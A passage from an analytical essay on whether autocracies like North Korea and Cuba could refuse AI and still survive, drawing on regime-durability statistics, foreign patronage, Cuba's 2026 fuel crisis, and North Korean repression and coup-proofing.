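Cuba belongs to a small group of autocracies that are much more likely to survive than the rest. Levitsky and Way (2022), in *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, call a regime revolutionary if a mass movement from outside the state overthrew the old order by force and then set out to remake society. Twenty regimes since 1900 meet this definition, but two fell within months, too soon to count among the 355 autocracies in the dataset. An estimated 71 percent of the other 18 lasted at least 30 years, compared with 19 percent of nonrevolutionary autocracies. This implies a yearly risk of collapse of about 1.1 percent for revolutionary regimes and 5.4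 percent for nonrevolutionary ones. Inkstick's *Revolutions and Lasting Change Part II* gives their average lifespans as nearly 40 years and 15 years, respectively.

Revolutionary regimes usually start out weak. Fidel Castro had no ruling party until 1965 and began with an army of about 5,000. These governments still seize property, attack churches or old elites, and try to spread the revolution abroad, which provokes armed resistance. Seventeen of the 20 revolutions led to civil or foreign war. Some regimes fall at this stage, as the Khmer Rouge did in Cambodia after provoking a war with Vietnam.

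The regimes that survive this conflict come out much stronger. Their leaders have learned to treat defection as treason. They have built a new army and police from their own fighters, so officers see the regime as theirs. The fighting has also destroyed most of the organisations that could lead an opposition. All this protects the regimes against splits at the top, coups and mass protest, the usual ways autocracies end. Cuba's army grew to 300,000 under the threat of an American invasion. Soldiers overthrew only two of the 20 regimes, in Bolivia and Guinea-Bissau. Both had softened their programmes early and so avoided the conflict that strengthened the others.

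The statistical evidence that revolutionary regimes last longer is strong on average but relies on a few cases. Lachapelle and colleagues find that a revolutionary regime has about a quarter of the yearly risk of breakdown of other autocracies with similar income, growth, population and oil. When they dropped the six longest-lived revolutionary regimes (Mexico, the Soviet Union, China, Vietnam, Cuba and Algeria), the rest had just under half the risk of other autocracies. When they also adjusted for whether a party, an army or a single strongman ruled, no clear difference remained. Dropping those six is a harsh test, because they fit the theory best.

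The dataset itself has survivorship bias because it leaves out governments that fell before the end of their first calendar year. This excludes two revolutionary regimes, Finland's in 1918 and Hungary's in 1919. With both added, revolutionary regimes still had only about 35 percent of other regimes' risk of falling.

North Korea is not among the 20, because Soviet occupation forces put Kim Il-sung in power. Lachapelle and colleagues treated it as a borderline case and repeated their analysis counting it as revolutionary. The Korean War gave the regime much of what a revolution would have given it, including a permanent enemy and an enormous army.

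Revolutionary origins lower the risk without removing it. Eleven of the 20 regimes have ended, including those of Albania and the Soviet Union.

### Four regimes that fell and one that has not

East Germany's communist regime lasted 40 years, and the country became part of West Germany in 1990. By most estimates, West German output per person was two or three times East Germany's. The gap between the two Koreas is much larger, at 28 to 1, so the size of the gap cannot explain why the East German regime fell and the North Korean one did not.

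A better explanation is that the East German regime depended on a foreign army. Soviet tanks had crushed an uprising there in 1953. Houle and colleagues trace the wave of 1989 to Mikhail Gorbachev's decision in 1988 to abandon the Brezhnev doctrine, under which Moscow used force to keep allied communist parties in power. In the autumn of 1989, Hungary let East Germans leave across its border with Austria, crowds marched in Leipzig, and the police did not shoot. North Korea and Cuba relied on their own forces, and the last Chinese troops had left North Korea in 1958.

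This explanation does not work for Albania, which had no Soviet garrison and left the Warsaw Pact in 1968. Its communists won power in a guerrilla war and isolated the country even more than Cuba's did. They broke with Moscow in 1961 and with Beijing in 1978, which left them without a patron. The founding ruler, Enver Hoxha, died in 1985. When students protested in December 1990, his successor, Ramiz Alia, allowed opposition parties. The one-party regime ended within months, and the former communists lost the 1992 election.

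Albania's regime fell despite its revolutionary origin, closed border and feared secret police, so even together these do not guarantee survival. North Korea, unlike Albania, still had China as a supplier. But Cuba survived with no major patron for most of the 1990s, which suggests that Alia's decision to legalise opposition parties also mattered. Neither Kim Jong-il nor Castro did so during the slump.

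The Soviet regime was far stronger than either. It lasted 74 years, and Levitsky and Way point out that it survived the German invasion of 1941, when Stalin seems to have expected his own colleagues to arrest him. It later matched the United States in nuclear weapons. But in the early 1980s Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff, warned that Soviet forces were falling behind American ones because the country was weak in electronics and computing. Gorbachev's reforms aimed early on to catch up in technology. They later extended to open debate and competitive elections, and the party lost control.

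The Soviet Union is the clearest case of selection pressure working through fear rather than conquest. Its leaders changed the system partly because it was falling behind, and the changes brought it down. Historians still disagree about how much the technological lag mattered compared with low oil prices, the cost of the arms race and Gorbachev's convictions.

North Korea's regime drew the opposite lesson from the collapse, blaming it on Western ideas and on reform itself, according to *Saving Socialism*, which draws on North Korean newspapers, magazines and leaders' writings. In 1997 the country's main newspaper dismissed what Eastern Europe had built as "imported socialism". The regime responded to the collapse with more indoctrination, a larger political role for the army and a nuclear weapons programme. Its published texts may not reflect what its leaders think, but its policies fit them.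 Castro also rejected Gorbachev's reforms, and in 1989 Cuba banned two Soviet magazines that promoted them. Rulers who have watched reformers fall have a reason to distrust later reforms, including any that involve AI.

Syria shows how poorly observers can judge when a regime will fall. In 2014, Geddes and colleagues described the Assad regime as "falling as we write". It lasted another ten years, with help from Russian aircraft and Iranian-backed fighters. By late 2024, Russia was occupied with its war in Ukraine, and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that had fought for Assad. Rebels attacked from the north-west in late November, the army gave way, and Bashar al-Assad fled to Moscow on 8 December, after 54 years of rule by his family.

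Syria's regime came out of military coups rather than the kind of revolution that Levitsky and Way associate with loyal armies. Armed opponents, some backed by Turkey, had also held part of the country for years. North Korea and Cuba have had no armed rivals on their own soil since the 1960s.

Eritrea's regime has also survived. Isaias Afwerki led a guerrilla army to victory over Ethiopia and has governed since independence in 1993 without holding a national election. Levitsky and Way class Eritrea as a revolutionary regime and rank it second only to North Korea among the world's most militarised autocracies. It fought every country on its land borders in the 1990s. It never had a patron on the scale of the Soviet Union, so a poor regime can last three decades without one. But North Korea and Cuba have each replaced their leader twice, while Eritrea has had only one ruler, and nobody knows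 whether its regime can outlive him.

Five hand-picked cases cannot give a failure rate, but they help show whether backwardness caused the regimes to fall. No richer rival removed any of the four fallen regimes for poor performance. Backwardness contributed indirectly, by persuading Soviet leaders to reform and by giving East Germans and Albanians a reason to leave or protest. The first premise of the case for refusal, that competition between states rarely removes a ruler for poor performance, therefore holds up fairly well, even though these four regimes fell.

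### Another 20 or 50 years

The yearly rates translate into chances of lasting for longer periods, if the risk stays constant and each year is independent of the last.

| Group | Yearly risk | 20 more years | 50 more years | 100 more years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military regimes | 13% | 6% | 0.1% | almost 0 |
| All autocracies since 1900 | 5.2% | 34% | 7% | 0.5% |
| Monarchies | 2% | 67% | 36% | 13% |
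| Revolutionary regimes | 1.1% | 80% | 57% | 32% |

The second row is the natural starting point for a lagging autocracy if we know nothing else about it. Such an autocracy has about a one in three chance of lasting 20 years and about a one in 14 chance of lasting 50.

The odds of survival should be higher for North Korea and Cuba, because lasting this long is evidence of sturdiness. Suppose that 10 regimes in 100 are sturdy, with a 1 percent risk of falling each year, and the other 90 are fragile, with a 6 percent risk. After 60 years, about five of the sturdy regimes and two of the fragile ones remain. A regime that old is therefore probably sturdy, even though few regimes were sturdy at the start. Survivorship bias weakens conclusions about other autocracies much more than conclusions about these two. The bottom row is a reasonable guess for both.

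The guess is still rough, because the 1.1 percent figure comes from the first 30 years of 18 regimes, and very few other regimes have lasted as long as those of North Korea and Cuba. Among the others, only those of Mexico, the Soviet Union, China and Vietnam have passed 70 years. The Soviet regime fell at 74 and the Mexican one at 85.

Breakdowns also come in waves. At a breakdown rate of 5.2 percent a year, about three of the 16 communist regimes that existed in 1988 would have fallen in four years, but 11 fell within a few years. A shock that hits many regimes at once can bring down some that had seemed stable for decades, and a regime's record in calm years gives little idea of how it would cope with such a shock.

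Cuba may be going through such a shock now. The United States cut off Cuba's oil supplies in January 2026 (The Straits Times, *‘Agony’ in Cuba amid third nationwide blackout in six months*, 2026). By mid-October, the national grid had collapsed eight times that year (The Rio Times, *Cuba Energy Crisis Explained*, 2026). The regimes in North Korea and Cuba count as survivors only up to the present, and Cuba's could fall soon.

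If refusing AI weakened a regime only somewhat, the effect would take a long time to show. Doubling a revolutionary regime's yearly risk of collapse would cut its chance of lasting 20 years from 80 to about 63 percent, and of lasting 50 years from 57 to about 32 percent. A ruler in his sixties might accept those odds, though he would have more reason to worry if he wanted to leave the country to a grandchild.

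The claim that a regime can survive indefinitely is much stronger than the claim that it can survive 20 or 50 years. If its yearly risk of falling stays constant, however small, its chance of survival shrinks toward zero over time. It has a real chance of lasting forever only if that risk keeps declining. If a yearly risk of 1.1 percent halved every 20 years, for example, the chance of never falling would be about 72 percent. Nothing in the record shows a decline like that. AI that watches and replaces disloyal subordinates might produce one, but a ruler who refused to delegate to AI would give that up.

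## Foreign patrons and resource rents

Neither North Korea nor Cuba has lived for long on what its own people produce. Other governments have sold them fuel below the market price, bought their exports above it, and hired their soldiers and doctors. This income is the least secure of the things that have kept the two regimes in power, because a patron can go bankrupt, change its mind or find a cheaper supplier.

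### What outside income buys a ruler

Suppose a ruler needs $1 billion a year for the army, the ruling circle and imported fuel. Raising it through a 20 percent tax requires a taxable economy of $5 billion, farmers and merchants who expect to keep the other 80 percent, and officials who can find out what they earn. Some of these people will grow rich enough to finance a rival. If a patron sends $1 billion worth of oil instead, the ruler only has to control the port where it arrives.

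Outside income also pays for things that taxes in a weak currency cannot. Foreign refineries and arms makers do not want Cuban pesos or North Korean won, so a stagnant economy with little to export soon runs short of fuel, spare parts and medicine. A patron can supply imports directly, as the Soviet Union did when it provided most of Cuba's weapons for free. The ruler decides who gets the imports, and can take away a car or a trading licence from any official who seems disloyal.

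The drawback is that a patron's government can quickly end its support with a single decision, such as stopping oil shipments. Tax revenue is less vulnerable because millions of taxpayers rarely stop paying in the same month.

### Whether patrons and oil keep autocrats in power

In *The Durability of Client Regimes* (2020), the political scientist Adam Casey tested whether sponsorship by a great power helps autocracies survive. He compared the autocracies that the Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and France sponsored between 1946 and 2010 with other autocracies, and found that only the Soviet clients were less likely to collapse.

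Casey attributes the difference to coups. American advisers trained professional armies that were separate from the ruling group and could remove the ruler. Soviet advisers put party officers into military units and had the secret police watch the commanders. In *Up in Arms* (2024), Casey concludes that obedient armies keep autocrats in power and that outside aid by itself does not.

His comparison cannot fully separate the effect of patrons' support from their choice of whom to support. Washington often took on governments already in danger, such as South Vietnam's, which would make American support look less effective than it was. Most of the communist regimes of 1988 were also gone soon after Moscow withdrew its protection. Still, his explanation fits North Korea and Cuba well, since both lost their Soviet subsidies around 1991 but kept the political officers and informers in their armies.

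Oil is the best-studied kind of rent. In *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival*, Wright, Frantz and Geddes (2015) compared each country with itself over time, so that lasting differences between countries such as Kuwait and Kenya could not distort the result. They found that growing oil income helps autocratic regimes survive, mainly by lowering the risk that a rival autocratic group takes over, but found no comparable protection against democratisation. Higher oil income was also associated with higher military spending, which may deter coups.

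In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo, the leading sceptics, used data on 168 countries going back as far as 1800 to test whether countries became more autocratic as they came to rely more on oil, gas and minerals. They found that countries did not, and that in many versions of the analysis they became slightly more democratic. Earlier studies had compared oil states with other states at a single point in time, and so blamed oil for autocracies that predated drilling, such as the Gulf monarchies.

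Both findings can be true, since a country becomes no more or less democratic when one junta overthrows another.

*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalyses Haber and Menaldo's data and finds that oil did hinder democracy from about 1980 onwards. Before governments nationalised their oil industries, mostly in the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit, leaving rulers little of it to spend. If the paper is right, the two centuries of data mix a long period in which oil could not have helped rulers much with a short one in which it could.

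There is therefore good evidence that income protects a ruler who controls it, but that evidence mainly concerns the danger of removal by other insiders. North Korea and Cuba have little oil, and a patron's money is less secure than oil revenue. Their own histories are better evidence of what happens when a patron stops paying.

### Cuba's patrons from Moscow to Caracas

From the early 1960s the Soviet Union usually paid Cuba well above the world price for sugar and sold it oil on easy terms. In the 1980s Cuba re-exported part of that oil for hard currency. The economist Carmelo Mesa-Lago estimates Soviet support between 1960 and 1990 at about $65 billion, most of which Cuba never had to repay. The total depends on how the sugar is valued. The subsidy looks very large when measured against the world price, but the United States and Europe also paid their favoured suppliers more than the world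 price.

Cuba's trade with the Soviet Union collapsed between 1990 and 1992. By official Cuban figures, output fell by about 35 percent from 1989 to 1993, and imports by roughly three quarters. Fidel Castro called the emergency the "Special Period in Time of Peace". Oxen replaced tractors, and Chinese bicycles replaced buses. More than 50,000 people developed a nerve disease that doctors linked to poor diet. The government drew up a "zero option", a plan for living without imported oil.

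The Cuban government never had to carry out the plan in full, because it found other sources of hard currency. In 1993 it legalised the dollar, which let Cubans spend money from relatives abroad, and permitted some self-employment. It turned most state farms into cooperatives, reopened farmers' markets in 1994, and invited foreign companies to build hotels, many in partnership with the armed forces. Growth resumed in 1994. The regime survived by making economic concessions, none of which gave Cubans a way to vote it out.

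Cuba gained a new patron in October 2000, when Venezuela's president, Hugo Chávez, agreed to send it 53,000 barrels of oil a day. Shipments peaked at about 100,000 barrels a day. Cuba paid largely by sending tens of thousands of doctors, nurses, teachers and sports trainers to Venezuela, along with security advisers who helped Chávez and his successor, Nicolás Maduro, watch their own officers. The advisers provided the kind of help that Casey credits with protecting Soviet clients. In 2004, with Venezuelan oil arriving, the Cuban government took the dollar out of circulation again and began to restrict self-employment.

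Cuba had survived about nine years without a major patron, partly because it could still import what it could afford. The US embargo kept out American goods and deterred some foreign companies, but Canadian, European and Latin American firms traded with the island, and tankers could sail to Havana if Cuba paid for the cargo.

### Cuba's fuel crisis of 2026

Venezuela's oil shipments to Cuba shrank as its oil industry decayed after 2014, and stopped in January 2026, after US forces captured Maduro. That month President Donald Trump threatened tariffs on any country that sells or gives oil to Cuba. *Cuba plunged into 3rd nationwide blackout in 2 weeks* (Rodriguez, 2026) dates the start of the shortage to that threat. Mexico, which had become an important supplier, suspended its shipments.

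On 5 February President Miguel Díaz-Canel said that no foreign fuel had arrived since December and brought back Castro's "zero option", a plan that includes extreme rationing, animals for transport and farm work, and charcoal for cooking (Miguel, 2026, *Díaz-Canel confirma que Cuba no ha recibido combustible desde diciembre*). Xinhua's *Cuba suffers another nationwide blackout* (2026) reports that only one large cargo of Russian crude, about 100,000 tonnes, had arrived by mid-September. That is roughly 730,000 barrels. Cuba produces 40 percent of the fuel it needs, according to Rodriguez. If it needs about 100,000 barrels a day, it has to import 60,000 of them, and the cargo replaced about 12 days of imports.

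The shortage hit a power system that was already failing. On 14 July the state utility expected 1,155 megawatts to be available against a peak demand of 3,150, according to Castillo (2026), in *Cuba Faces Another Nationwide Power Outage as Energy System Crumbles*. Lack of fuel had idled 890 megawatts of small generators, a little under half of the shortfall. Breakdowns at old plants, some without major maintenance for over a decade, made up much of the rest. The blockade also contributes to the breakdowns by keeping out spare parts, according to the Associated Press in ABC News' *Cuba hit with another blackout* (2026). Parts of Havana have gone more than 30 hours at a stretch without power and some rural areas more than 70, according to The Straits Times, and hospitals have cancelled tens of thousands of operations.

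News outlets give different totals for the collapses of the whole grid, but most of the differences come from what they count. The dates they report add up to eight in 2026:

| Month | National collapses | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|
| March | 2 (16 and 21 March) | 2 |
| July | 3 (6, 10 and 14 July) | 5 |
| August | 2 (one on 2 August) | 7 |
| September | 1 (18 September) | 8 |

Morales (2026), in *Cuba's Power Grid Faces Slow Recovery After Eighth Nationwide Blackout in 2026*, gives the same total. CBS News' *Cuba's power grid collapses again, leaving millions without electricity* describes the September collapse as "at least" the sixth since January, which is consistent with eight. The Straits Times counted the collapse of 6 July as the third of the year and the eighth since late 2024, which implies five before 2026 and a total of 13 by 18 September. Regional failures do not belong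 in the count. One cut off the west of the island on 4 March, and another hit Santiago de Cuba and Guantánamo on 25 October, as The Rio Times' *Cuba Grid Fails Again in 2 Eastern Provinces* (2026) reports.

Cuba's government has made economic concessions but refused political ones. On 18 June the National Assembly approved 176 economic measures. They would greatly reduce state control of the economy if carried out, but the government often failed to carry out earlier reforms. The US State Department dismissed the measures as "superficial smoke signals". Díaz-Canel said they came from 10 to 15 years of Cuban discussion and ruled out a "capitalist restoration", according to Torres (2026), in *Díaz-Canel Firmly Rejects Political Change*.

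Cuba and the United States disagree about whether they are negotiating. In July a Cuban deputy foreign minister, Carlos Fernández de Cossío, confirmed that Cuba had accepted a communication channel proposed by Washington, but said it had produced nothing because the Americans set conditions (Ramirez, *Cuban Regime Admits to Accepting U.S. Communication Channel*, 2026). In early October Cuba's top diplomat in Washington denied that negotiations were under way, while the State Department insisted that talks were continuing without results (14ymedio, *Cuba y EE UU se comunican por WhatsApp y teléfono*, 2026).

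*U.S.-Cuba Talks Stall Over Diaz-Canel's Ouster Condition, Reports The Atlantic* (Vasquez, 2026) summarises an investigation by The Atlantic into the deadlock. According to the investigation, a grandson of Raúl Castro acted as go-between, and the talks stalled when Washington made Díaz-Canel's removal a condition of any agreement. Havana also refused to privatise the energy sector in exchange for fuel and humanitarian aid.

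Cuba's position had not changed by the start of December. In early November, Foreign Minister Bruno Rodríguez called the fuel blockade an act of war and refused to accept political change as a condition (Cubadebate, *Bruno Rodríguez*, 2026). On 20 November, Díaz-Canel again offered to talk with Washington, provided it did not question Cuba's political system (Soto, *Cuban Leader Invites Dialogue with U.S. but Demands No Criticism*, 2026). On 1 December, he said that the island had suffered greatly for defending its sovereignty (Godoy, *Cuba*, 2026).

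A slump alone would not normally bring down a revolutionary regime like Cuba's. The UN's economic commission for Latin America forecasts that Cuban output will shrink by 6.5 percent in 2026, a smaller contraction than that of the early 1990s. By Lachapelle and colleagues' estimates, a fall of 6.5 percent would raise such a regime's yearly risk of collapse from 1.1 to about 1.3 percent.

But Cuba now risks losing access to the world oil market as well as a subsidy. In the 1990s it could replace Soviet oil with whatever it could afford on that market, but in 2026 the United States is trying to cut it off. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in August that there were no "escape valves", and *La coartada de la “válvula de escape”* (2026), published by the state outlet Cubadebate, treats that remark as the core of American policy. The Special Period is therefore a weak guide to whether the regime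 will survive this crisis. The statistical estimates are also of limited use, because they come mostly from ordinary slumps and cover few regimes with a neighbouring superpower trying to cut off their fuel.

### North Korea's loss of Soviet aid and the famine

Soviet, Chinese and East European aid paid for much of North Korea's reconstruction after the Korean War. When Moscow and Beijing fell out around 1960, Kim Il-sung took help from both and let each worry that he might side with the other. By the late 1980s more than half of his country's trade was with the Soviet Union, which let North Korea run up debts it never repaid.

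In 1991 Moscow began to demand that North Korea pay world prices in hard currency. By 1993 imports from Russia had fallen to about a tenth of their late-1980s level. With less fuel, harvests quickly shrank, because North Korean farms relied heavily on fertiliser made from coal and oil and on electric pumps to water the rice fields. China covered part of the gap until 1994, when it cut its grain exports because of shortages at home. Floods in 1995 and 1996 then ruined crops and destroyed grain stores.

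During the shortage, the state protected rations for the army, officials and Pyongyang as far as it could. It let deliveries to the industrial towns of the north-east fail early, so the people least able to threaten the regime suffered most.

Nobody counted the dead, and estimates differ by more than a factor of ten:

| Estimate | Deaths | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| North Korean officials | 220,000 | Government statement |
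| Spoorenberg and Schwekendiek (2012) | 240,000–420,000 | Censuses of 1993 and 2008 |
| Goodkind and West (2001) | 600,000–1 million | Demographic models, with death rates from surveys and other famines |
| Good Friends, a South Korean aid group | About 3 million or more | Interviews with refugees in China |

The highest figure is the least reliable. Most of the refugees came from the north-east, where hunger was worst, so applying their families' death rates to the whole country exaggerates the toll. The census estimate avoids that problem but relies on North Korean statistics, and the government had a motive to hide deaths and 15 years to prepare the second census. The toll was most likely between 250,000 and one million, or about 1 to 5 percent of the population.

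Foreign governments, including the regime's enemies, then sent aid. The United States alone gave North Korea more than $1.3 billion in food, fuel and other aid between 1995 and 2008. Haggard and Noland (2007) found in *Famine in North Korea* that the regime cut its own commercial food imports as the aid arrived, which freed hard currency for other uses. Food aid can therefore work as a rent for the ruler even if all of it reaches the hungry.

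### Markets and Chinese trade

Markets replaced the ration system through which the state, with help from its patrons, had fed people. The regime has tolerated these markets but never fully accepted them. It relaxed price controls in 2002 and banned private grain trading in 2005. In late 2009 it made everyone exchange 100 old won for one new won and set a low limit on how much each household could exchange. Merchants lost much of their savings, trade froze and prices soared. Within months the regime let the markets reopen, and it reportedly executed the official it blamed. By then the state could no longer feed the country without private traders.

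China became the main supplier of nearly everything else. Since the mid-2010s it has usually accounted for more than 90 percent of North Korea's recorded trade, and it supplies oil through a pipeline under the border river. Its motives are mostly strategic, since it does not want American troops on its border or refugees from a collapsing neighbour. China voted for the UN sanctions of 2016 and 2017, which banned most North Korean exports. The regime made up part of the loss with cybercrime and the wages of IT workers posing as other nationalities.

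The best test of how much the regime needs this trade came in January 2020, when it closed the border to keep out Covid-19. Trade with China fell from about $2.8 billion in 2019 to about $0.3 billion in 2021. Food and medicine ran short, but there was no sign of a threat to Kim Jong-un. This suggests that the regime can survive a long interruption in most imports. It does not show that the regime could survive losing its patron for good, because China could have resumed deliveries in an emergency and crude oil probably continued to flow.

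Geography also makes North Korea harder to cut off than Cuba. Cuba's fuel imports have to come by sea, and the United States can threaten whoever sends them. North Korea can get fuel overland from China and Russia, both nuclear powers, so a blockade would need their consent.

### Payment for shells and soldiers

Russia returned as a patron in 2023, when it ran short of ammunition in Ukraine. North Korea has since supplied shells and missiles, about 15,000 combat troops, and workers for Russian building sites and factories. Lim Soo-ho, a researcher at an institute attached to South Korea's intelligence service, values the arms and troop deployments at about $11 billion by late 2025 and projects $16 billion by the end of 2026 (Park 2026, *NK's economic growth is 'temporary' thanks to Russia-Ukraine war, study says*).

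That implies about $5 billion in 2026, around 15 percent of North Korea's 2025 national income, which the Bank of Korea puts at $33.8 billion. The comparison is loose, because the Bank uses South Korean prices and because a shipment's value is not the same as what Russia paid for it. Even so, the sum is larger than North Korea's annual trade with China before the pandemic.

Munitions account for nearly all of the $5 billion North Korea earns from Russia. In 2024 South Korean intelligence estimated that Russia was paying about $2,000 a month for each North Korean soldier. That comes to $360 million a year for 15,000 soldiers, or about 7 percent of the total. Russia pays even less for each North Korean worker.

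The Bank of Korea estimates that North Korean output grew by 3.5 percent in 2025. The Korea Times reports that the bank attributes this growth to cooperation with Russia, more trade with China and state building projects. Construction grew by 6.3 percent, mining and manufacturing by 4.9 percent, and services by 1.8 percent. Total output is now above its 2017 level, so the economy has recovered what it lost to sanctions and the closed border.

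Lim calls this growth a "temporary war windfall". He argues that most of it comes from heavy industry and construction, that shells and new factories do little for ordinary households, and that the arms plants will be useless if Russia stops ordering. He also accuses the regime of funding itself through an inflation tax, in which a government pays its bills with newly printed money. This raises prices and transfers purchasing power from everyone who holds the currency to the state. Between early 2024 and the third quarter of 2026, the market price of rice rose by 599 percent and the price of a US dollar by 646 percent.

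Rice cost seven times as many won as before, but a dollar bought about seven and a half times as many, so rice became about 6 percent cheaper in dollars. Officials and merchants who hold foreign money have lost nothing. Households' savings in won have lost most of their value, unless they were spent early.

Lim is probably right that the boom depends on the war. But the claim that the plants would immediately become useless is too strong, since North Korea could refill its own stockpiles or look for other customers, and part of the growth comes from China. His argument is also about living standards, which have never decided whether the regime survives. A windfall that goes to the army, the arms industry and people with dollars can help keep a ruler in power while it lasts, and the regime has survived the loss of a patron before.

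### What a richer patron could afford

If AI made the leading economies much richer, supporting a poor regime would cost them a smaller share of their output. It is already cheap:

| Support | Cost a year | Share of patron's output today | Share if output were ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia pays North Korea at Lim's 2026 rate | $5 billion | about 0.2% | about 0.02% |
| China buys all the oil that Cuba must import | $2 billion | about 0.01% | about 0.001% |

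The second row is hypothetical and assumes 60,000 barrels a day at $89, roughly the price in October 2026. Food would cost even less. In a bad year North Korea can be about a million tonnes of grain short, and that much wheat costs around $250 million.

A regime's basic needs also do not grow when other countries get richer. North Korea's 26 million people would need the same amount of rice if China's economy were ten times its present size. A patron that wanted a backward ally to survive could keep it fed and fuelled at very little expense, and the ally could refuse AI in its ministries for as long as the patron kept paying. This is a strong point in favour of the view that rulers can refuse AI, because the patron can afford the support more easily as the gap widens.

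Cuba's present trouble shows that a patron's greater wealth helps a client only if cost was what held the patron back. China could pay for all of Cuba's missing oil with 0.01 percent of its economic output, but it has sent solar panels instead. Suppliers stay away because they fear American tariffs, and cheaper oil would not change that. If a patron and the United States both became ten times richer, the patron could afford the oil more easily, but the United States could also offer larger rewards and threaten larger penalties.

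Defence is another exception, because a regime needs weapons good enough to deter its enemies, and that standard rises as the enemies' technology improves. If those enemies used AI to direct their missiles, drones and air defences, a patron might have to supply similar systems. These could cost far more than grain, and the patron might not trust its client with them.

### What clients would have left to sell

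Much of this support has been trade, although the calculation so far assumes it is a gift. AI may lower the price of what client states sell. If a machine could do a North Korean soldier's job for $500 a month, Russia would have no reason to pay $2,000 for the soldier.

The two regimes are exposed in different ways. North Korea earns only a small part of its Russian income from troops, so military robots alone would do limited damage. It earns much more from munitions. Russia buys North Korean shells because its own factories cannot make enough. If AI let Russia build and run new arms plants with few workers, it could do without the imports, and North Korea would lose most of the $5 billion. That would take time even with very capable AI, because shells also require steel, explosives and machine tools, and an army at war buys whatever it can get now.

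Cuba sells more skilled labour and fewer goods. Its medical missions have long been among its largest sources of foreign income, and the United States is already pressing developing countries to do without them, as Fernández de Cossío complained in Xinhua's *Cuba afirma inexistencia de avances en contactos con EE. UU* (2026). AI would give those countries an alternative, because a rural clinic could use it for diagnosis and employ local nurses for the rest without upsetting the United States. Cuban surgeons and nurses would stay in demand longer than Cuban general practitioners, because their manual skills are harder to automate.

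Some of what clients offer does not depend on labour, such as North Korea's location on China's border or Cuba's near Florida. China supports North Korea largely for its position, so that relationship is less exposed to AI than North Korea's relationship with Russia. It could still weaken if territory came to matter less in war, for example because long-range weapons made a buffer of a few hundred kilometres worth little. Minerals might even gain value. Cuba has large deposits of nickel and cobalt, and demand for both would probably rise if the world economy grew faster. A ruler who sold the mining rights to a foreign company with its own machines would receive a rent that requires almost no workers, much as the rulers of oil states do.

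Suppose both effects of AI occur together, so that Russia's output grows tenfold and it learns to make for $0.5 billion what it now buys from North Korea for $5 billion. To keep North Korea's income unchanged, Russia would have to give it the other $4.5 billion. That gift would take only about 0.02 percent of Russia's output, a tenth of the share it now spends on these purchases. Russia could therefore afford its support more easily, but it now pays because it needs the shells. Once it could make them more cheaply itself, it would need another reason to pay and could more easily stop.

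A patron that gives more than it gets is also likely to want a say in how the client governs. Soviet advisers reorganised their clients' armies. A patron that relied on AI might insist that its own systems track the fuel it sends, run the ports or supervise the client's air defences, partly to keep officials from stealing. The ruler would then have kept power by delegating to AI controlled by a foreign government. A regime in desperate need can still refuse such terms, as Cuba did when it rejected fuel in exchange for privatising its energy sector. Cuba has held out for less than a year so far.

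## Repression, elite loyalty and closed borders

Outside income keeps an autocrat in power only if the regime can also guard against popular revolts and coups by insiders. Byman and Lind describe how North Korea does both. Teachers, informers, police and soldiers do most of this work. A ruler who needs a large staff to stay in power has more to gain from AI that could replace it, so the number of people involved matters to whether rulers can refuse AI.

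### Preventing a revolt

Revolutions usually need leaders from groups with some independence, such as clergy, students, organised workers and business owners. Kim Il-sung's government took business owners' property and eliminated the clergy. It turned intellectuals into technicians and propagandists, and put everyone aged 18 to 28 into a party youth league. No club or union exists outside the party, so people have few chances to meet others they could trust in a conspiracy.

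One violent campaign destroyed these groups, but preventing new ones from forming takes constant supervision. Every North Korean belongs to a neighbourhood unit of 30 to 50 families under an official, usually a middle-aged woman, who watches for anything improper. At four people to a family, a population of 26 million needs between 130,000 and 220,000 of these officials. The system costs the state little because they already live on the streets they watch.

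The regime also teaches loyalty. One estimate that Byman and Lind cite puts political education at 35 percent of elementary schooling and 40 percent of university study. It covers the Kim family's heroism, the doctrine of self-reliance called *juche*, and hatred of Japan and the United States. When smuggled films made it hard to deny that South Koreans were rich, the regime began to admit their wealth and credited its own army with keeping the peace that made it possible. Outsiders do not know how many people believe any of this, but because everyone has to recite the same lines, doubters cannot tell who else has doubts.

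North Korea uses force against anyone its teaching fails to convince. Informers report to several agencies, and friends who would discuss politics in private fall silent when a third person joins them. The state may also punish an offender's parents, siblings and children. It therefore needs fewer police, because relatives have a strong reason to stop each other from taking risks. Byman and Lind gave a figure of perhaps 200,000 people in political prison camps in 2010. In *Situation of human rights in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2025), the UN human rights office (OHCHR) found at least four camps still operating, though it heard that officials now punish relatives less rigorously.

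These methods kept the North Korean regime in power through the famine of the 1990s. The historian Andrei Lankov, whom Byman and Lind quote, wrote that the starving farmers died without rebelling.

### Preventing a coup

Estimates of the size of North Korea's ruling circle range from 200 to 5,000 people, according to Byman and Lind. Members get apartments in Pyongyang, imported cars and posts in trading companies that handle foreign currency. A group this small is cheap to keep happy. Giving 5,000 people gifts worth $20,000 each per year would cost $100 million, about 2 percent of what North Korea may earn from Russia in 2026.

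A class system called *songbun* sorts the whole population into "core", "wavering" and "hostile" families, mostly by what their ancestors did before and during the Korean War. Core families get better jobs and food, but any member can lose that status because of one relative's mistake. Their privileges depend on the regime, so they have a lot to lose if it falls.

The regime also relies on coup-proofing, because gifts alone do not stop an ambitious general. Coup-proofing means arranging forces, posts and rewards so that insiders cannot overthrow the ruler. Relatives and old schoolmates hold the sensitive posts. Several agencies spy on the army, the party and one another, and each reports separately to the leader. A Guard Command of about 50,000 troops, with its own tanks and artillery, protects the leader against the regular army, and the Pyongyang Defence Command adds another 70,000.

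This method needs more armed people than any other, but it also weakens the army. Byman and Lind expect North Korean forces to fight badly because the regime picks commanders for loyalty, keeps some of the best units at home and discourages officers from talking to each other.

Foreign powers help the regime survive in two ways, neither of which requires the regime to have many people. Their hostility gives it an excuse for hardship and for its police. Their fear that a collapse would bring refugees and unsecured nuclear weapons makes them willing to pay. Byman and Lind count more than $6 billion in aid to North Korea from South Korea, the United States, China and Japan between the late 1990s and 2010.

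They also raise a good objection to their own account. Strong regimes can maintain informers and guard divisions, so these may be signs of strength rather than its cause. They reply that informers plainly make plotting harder, and that any regime able to use such methods will use them. This is convincing, but it does not show how much each method contributes. North Korea has used all of them at once for decades, so nobody knows which it could safely give up or hand to a machine.

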